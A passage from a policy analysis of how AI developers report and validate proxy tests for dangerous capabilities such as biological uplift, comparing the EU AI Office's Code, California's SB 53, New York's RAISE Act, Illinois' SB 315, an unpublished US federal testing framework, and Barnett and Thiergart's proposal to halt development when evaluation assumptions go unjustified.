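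GovAI makes nine recommendations and treats five as priorities. Three of those five concern proxies, including one that developers should report biological uplift in a standard format. This would help even with results from a single company, such as the two different uplift ratios that Anthropic reported for the same model. With a standard format, readers could see whether the participants, the control group's resources or the scoring had changed, though the format would not make a proxy valid.

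Another recommendation is that developers link each capability threshold to a named response, so that readers know what a developer has promised to do if its model crosses the threshold. Readers would also need to know which test scores count as crossing it. Otherwise, the developer could avoid the response by interpreting the scores generously.

GovAI also wants developers to assess "trusted access" programmes, which can give approved users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Existing evaluations have concentrated on the standard public version, and a proxy score from that version could greatly understate what an approved user could get. SecureBio found a large difference when it tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological filters.

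Some of GovAI's recommendations would require the AI Office to issue new guidance or revise the Code. GovAI has some stake in the office's response because it hosts STREAM and belongs to the consortium developing the office's tests. The comparability problem exists regardless of that stake, and it extends beyond Europe. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* points out that a regulator in Canada or Singapore could not easily reuse an evaluation written for the AI Office, because there is no agreed methodology. It cites a proposal by RAND researchers for an EU task force on evaluation standards, which would add "portability" to the Code's three requirements.

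### California's summaries

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires the developers it covers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework.

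A summary of results alone would not satisfy the law, because the developer also has to summarise the assessments. But the law doesn't define a summary, and a developer could plausibly comply by publishing something like this (fictional) paragraph:

"We assessed biological risk with internal question sets and expert review. The model remained below the threshold in our framework. One outside organisation took part in testing. We applied the safeguards our framework requires at this level."

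This paragraph does not name the proxies, give the scores, or offer any reason to think that the tests are valid. A court might require more detail, but the law only encourages developers to follow industry best practice in these reports.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. However, a developer that never includes its rule-out threshold in the summary apparently doesn't have to explain the omission, because it hasn't redacted anything.

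The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may do more to improve the use of proxies. If a developer ran a trial in which models with low scores on its test still helped novices, then published a low score as evidence of safety, that could well be misleading. A developer that had never checked the test would be on firmer legal ground, since the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban therefore discourages developers from concealing evidence that a proxy is unreliable, but it may also discourage them from looking for such evidence.

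The law also makes developers follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to justify every proxy and then fails to, the state's Attorney General can sue the developer. A vague framework carries less legal risk, which gives developers a reason to avoid naming specific tests and scores.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also makes some proxies more relevant than others. The definition covers "expert-level assistance" with weapons, but excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. A quiz on published facts therefore reveals little about the risk that the law covers. An uplift study measures that risk better because its control group can use the internet, but the law doesn't require such a study.

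The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The state government doesn't routinely see the tests either. Every three months, developers send its Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The same short paragraph would therefore probably satisfy the New York act.

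The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs in some ways. It requires the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail", which gives the state a better basis for objecting to vague thresholds. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive the summaries on internal use. The act's rulemaking section might allow the state to specify what a summary must contain. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

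Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises it as requiring the same kind of framework and summaries of risk assessments, so the published report probably doesn't have to name a proxy either. But Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

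*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests in its framework and applied its thresholds correctly, even if the tests had little to do with the real danger. The auditor would have to consider whether the tests were valid only if the developer had promised in its framework to use valid tests. The law also has rules about publishing audit results, so the public should learn something from the audits, but how much it learns about proxies will depend largely on what developers put in their frameworks.

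### The unpublished federal framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to give federal officials early access to their leading models, as much as 30 days ahead of release. Companies are free to decline. The White House had finalised a framework for testing those models by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still confidential.

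Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which proxies the government used or what scores would worry it. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results, or even disclose whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". Readers cannot infer much about the model's safety from his statement, because they don't know what the government tested.

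The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release the framework. The White House could presumably describe the types of tests and what the scores mean without revealing any questions.

### Barnett and Thiergart's stricter rule

Developers can comply with all the state laws while relying on a proxy that nobody has validated. A proposal by Barnett and Thiergart would make that much harder by requiring each developer to publish and justify every assumption behind its evaluations, including the assumption that its proxies are valid. Outside experts would review the justifications. A developer could keep an assumption private if publishing it would be unsafe, for example because it would alert attackers to a new way to cause harm.

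Development and some releases would have to stop if the evaluations showed too high a probability of danger, if the developer failed to provide the list, or if its justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

One objection is that developers lack the evidence to meet this standard, so the rule would halt most work on the most capable models. Barnett and Thiergart's own doubts about tests of autonomy and forecasts of future models support this objection. A developer with excellent biological tests might still have to stop training new models because it had not proven an assumption about autonomy. Even the biological evidence would probably fall short, since the 2025 laboratory trial cannot show whether a low score on a written test rules out useful help to novices.

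Barnett and Thiergart say developers should probably keep running evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions, because the results are still informative, but shouldn't use the results to argue that a system is safe. This answers the worry that the rule would make testing pointless, but the rule would still require a halt. They appear to accept this, since they acknowledge that many of the assumptions can't be justified now and still recommend stopping.

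Whether that is reasonable depends on how harmful a mistaken release would be compared with an unnecessary delay. Suppose a model fails the weaker proxy from the earlier worked example, which only 70% of dangerous models pass. A regulator who considers a mistaken release five times as harmful as a delay would let the developer continue, but one who considers it 100 times as harmful would not. Better evidence about the proxy would help both regulators, but they would still disagree about how much worse a mistaken release is than a delay.

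The rule might halt less work than the objection suggests. A developer could stop claiming that its model lacks a dangerous capability, assume the model has it, and base its safety case on safeguards. OpenAI already does this for biology at the High level. But tests of safeguards also depend on assumptions, such as that attackers will use methods similar to the testers'. OpenAI would still need valid proxies to show that its model was below the Critical level.

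In practice, the rule would also penalize developers heavily for being honest. A developer might have to stop work if it admitted that nobody had compared its test with a more realistic task, but might avoid this by presenting a weak expert opinion as strong evidence. Reviewers would have to catch the exaggeration, and few people are qualified to do that.

### Disclosure without a halt

A milder rule would require the same list of assumptions but allow development to continue regardless of the answers. For each proxy, the developer would disclose the validation evidence suggested earlier as an addition to STREAM and explain why it still relied on the test. Developers could comply immediately, even without such evidence, and would have less reason to exaggerate.

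A disclosure rule would suit California's existing approach. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and is much narrower than an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. The weakness of a disclosure rule is that a developer could admit every year that it had not validated its main test and still release increasingly capable models. The law would not require it to run a trial, though publicity might embarrass it into doing so.

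Regulators could strengthen the milder rule without stopping development by refusing to count a low score on a proxy as evidence of safety unless the developer can justify the proxy. A developer who couldn't would have to find better evidence or protect the model as if it had the dangerous capability. This keeps Barnett and Thiergart's principle that nobody should conclude more from a test than its assumptions support. It would also reward developers for validating their tests, since a well-supported low score could spare them extra safeguards. The change would be less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

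The AI Office may be able to introduce a disclosure rule like this through guidance, since developers already have to justify their conclusions to the office. In California, the legislature would probably have to amend the law before the state could require it. A developer could also commit to the rule in its own published framework, and the Attorney General could then enforce it.
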